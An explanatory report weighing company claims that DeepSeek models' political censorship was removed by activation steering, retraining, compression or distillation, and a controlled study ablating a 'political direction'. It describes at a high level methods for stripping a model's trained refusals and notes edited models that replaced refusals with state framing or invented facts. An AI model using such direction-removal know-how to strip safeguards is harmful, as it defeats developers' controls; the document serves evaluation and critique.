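Only one of the three best-known company claims about altering DeepSeek involves a method that uses directions. In 2025, CTGT said that its method "directly locates and modifies the internal features responsible for censorship", without harming the model's capabilities or accuracy. VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions* reports that CTGT changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. On 100 sensitive queries, the share the model answered rose from 32% to 96%.

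That increase is far too large to be chance, but it measures willingness to answer, not accuracy. CTGT described the remaining 4% as extremely explicit content, so the list was not purely political. VentureBeat gives no benchmark scores for the capability claim and mentions no tests by anyone outside CTGT.

The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity used curated questions and answers on about 300 topics that experts had identified. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of over 1,000 examples in several languages, scored by people and language models. Perplexity also compared the new model with the original on MMLU, DROP (questions about a text) and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

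Perplexity's evaluation is better evidence about capability than CTGT's because it compares the retrained model with the original and includes problems that need long solutions. But Perplexity goes too far in concluding from scores "on par" with the original that retraining had "no impact" on core reasoning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so it could easily miss a moderate loss. The results are also Perplexity's own. Because the method was retraining, they provide little evidence about whether the restrictions lay along a direction.

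The Spanish company Multiverse Computing used compression to shrink DeepSeek R1 and remove its censorship. *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, a summary by fleahunter on a news aggregator, reports that Multiverse more than halved the model's size and had GPT-5 judge its answers to politically sensitive questions. Multiverse said the answers were as factual as those of Western models. Multiverse Computing (2025) says it has documented its steps so that others can review them, which is welcome but does not by itself verify the claim.

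Compression also makes the result harder to interpret, because it can change a model's answers and abilities on its own. To isolate the effect of trying to remove political restrictions, Multiverse would need to compare its model with one that was only compressed, by the same amount.

### Models trained on DeepSeek's answers

In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* reported on a study by the company CTGT, which trained other models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested whether DeepSeek's political restrictions carried over. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that these models started from GPT-OSS, an open American model.

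CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Great Leap Forward paired with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, the scores for the teacher model's answers differed by 45 points between Chinese and other subjects. Each student model's gap was within 1 point of the gap for the model it started from.

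Semafor's headline overstates this result. GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's restrictions, so the training could not have removed them. The training data covered financial problems and contained nothing sensitive about China. The study shows that one teacher model's restrictions did not transfer to one family of student models through unrelated material, but, as Semafor notes, it does not establish why.

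CTGT's 2025 claim is a reason not to generalise. The model it altered then, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was also based on an American model, Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Yet it answered only 32% of the sensitive queries before CTGT altered it. Some of the refusals may have come from Llama's own safety training, and running the same queries on the original Llama would have shown whether they did. CTGT's founder expects restrictions to carry over most readily when the student model is also Chinese, and the company plans to test this with Qwen.

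### Company claims and controlled experiments

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tested the idea behind CTGT's 2025 claim more stringently on four open models. Its author also works for an AI company, but he published his code and data. Removing a political direction ended the restrictions in most of the models, and three of the four then gave accurate answers. The fourth invented facts in 72% of its answers, for example by describing the wrong historical event, and a test that only counts answered questions would have scored those answers as successes.

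The study also removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as random ones, to check that the effect was specific to politics. None of the published company figures includes such a control.

Refusal counts can greatly understate avoidance. In one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers' use of the Chinese government's framing rose to the top of the study's scale. The same shift appears in models that process images. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* found slanted framing in about half of the trials with highly sensitive material and in none with the least sensitive. An edit to a model could therefore raise the share of questions answered by replacing refusals with propaganda.

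Small samples and automatic judges can also mislead. When *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* screened 46 models with 8 prompts per condition, many seemed to treat Chinese subjects differently. With 32 prompts, only a few Chinese models still did. The AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

The controlled experiment makes CTGT's central claim more plausible, because removing a direction lifted restrictions in other models. It also gives reason to doubt the claim that accuracy survives, since one model in four lost accuracy. Perplexity's claim is the easiest to check, because anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and R1 1776, run them under the same conditions, and compare the truth of their answers as well as their benchmark scores.
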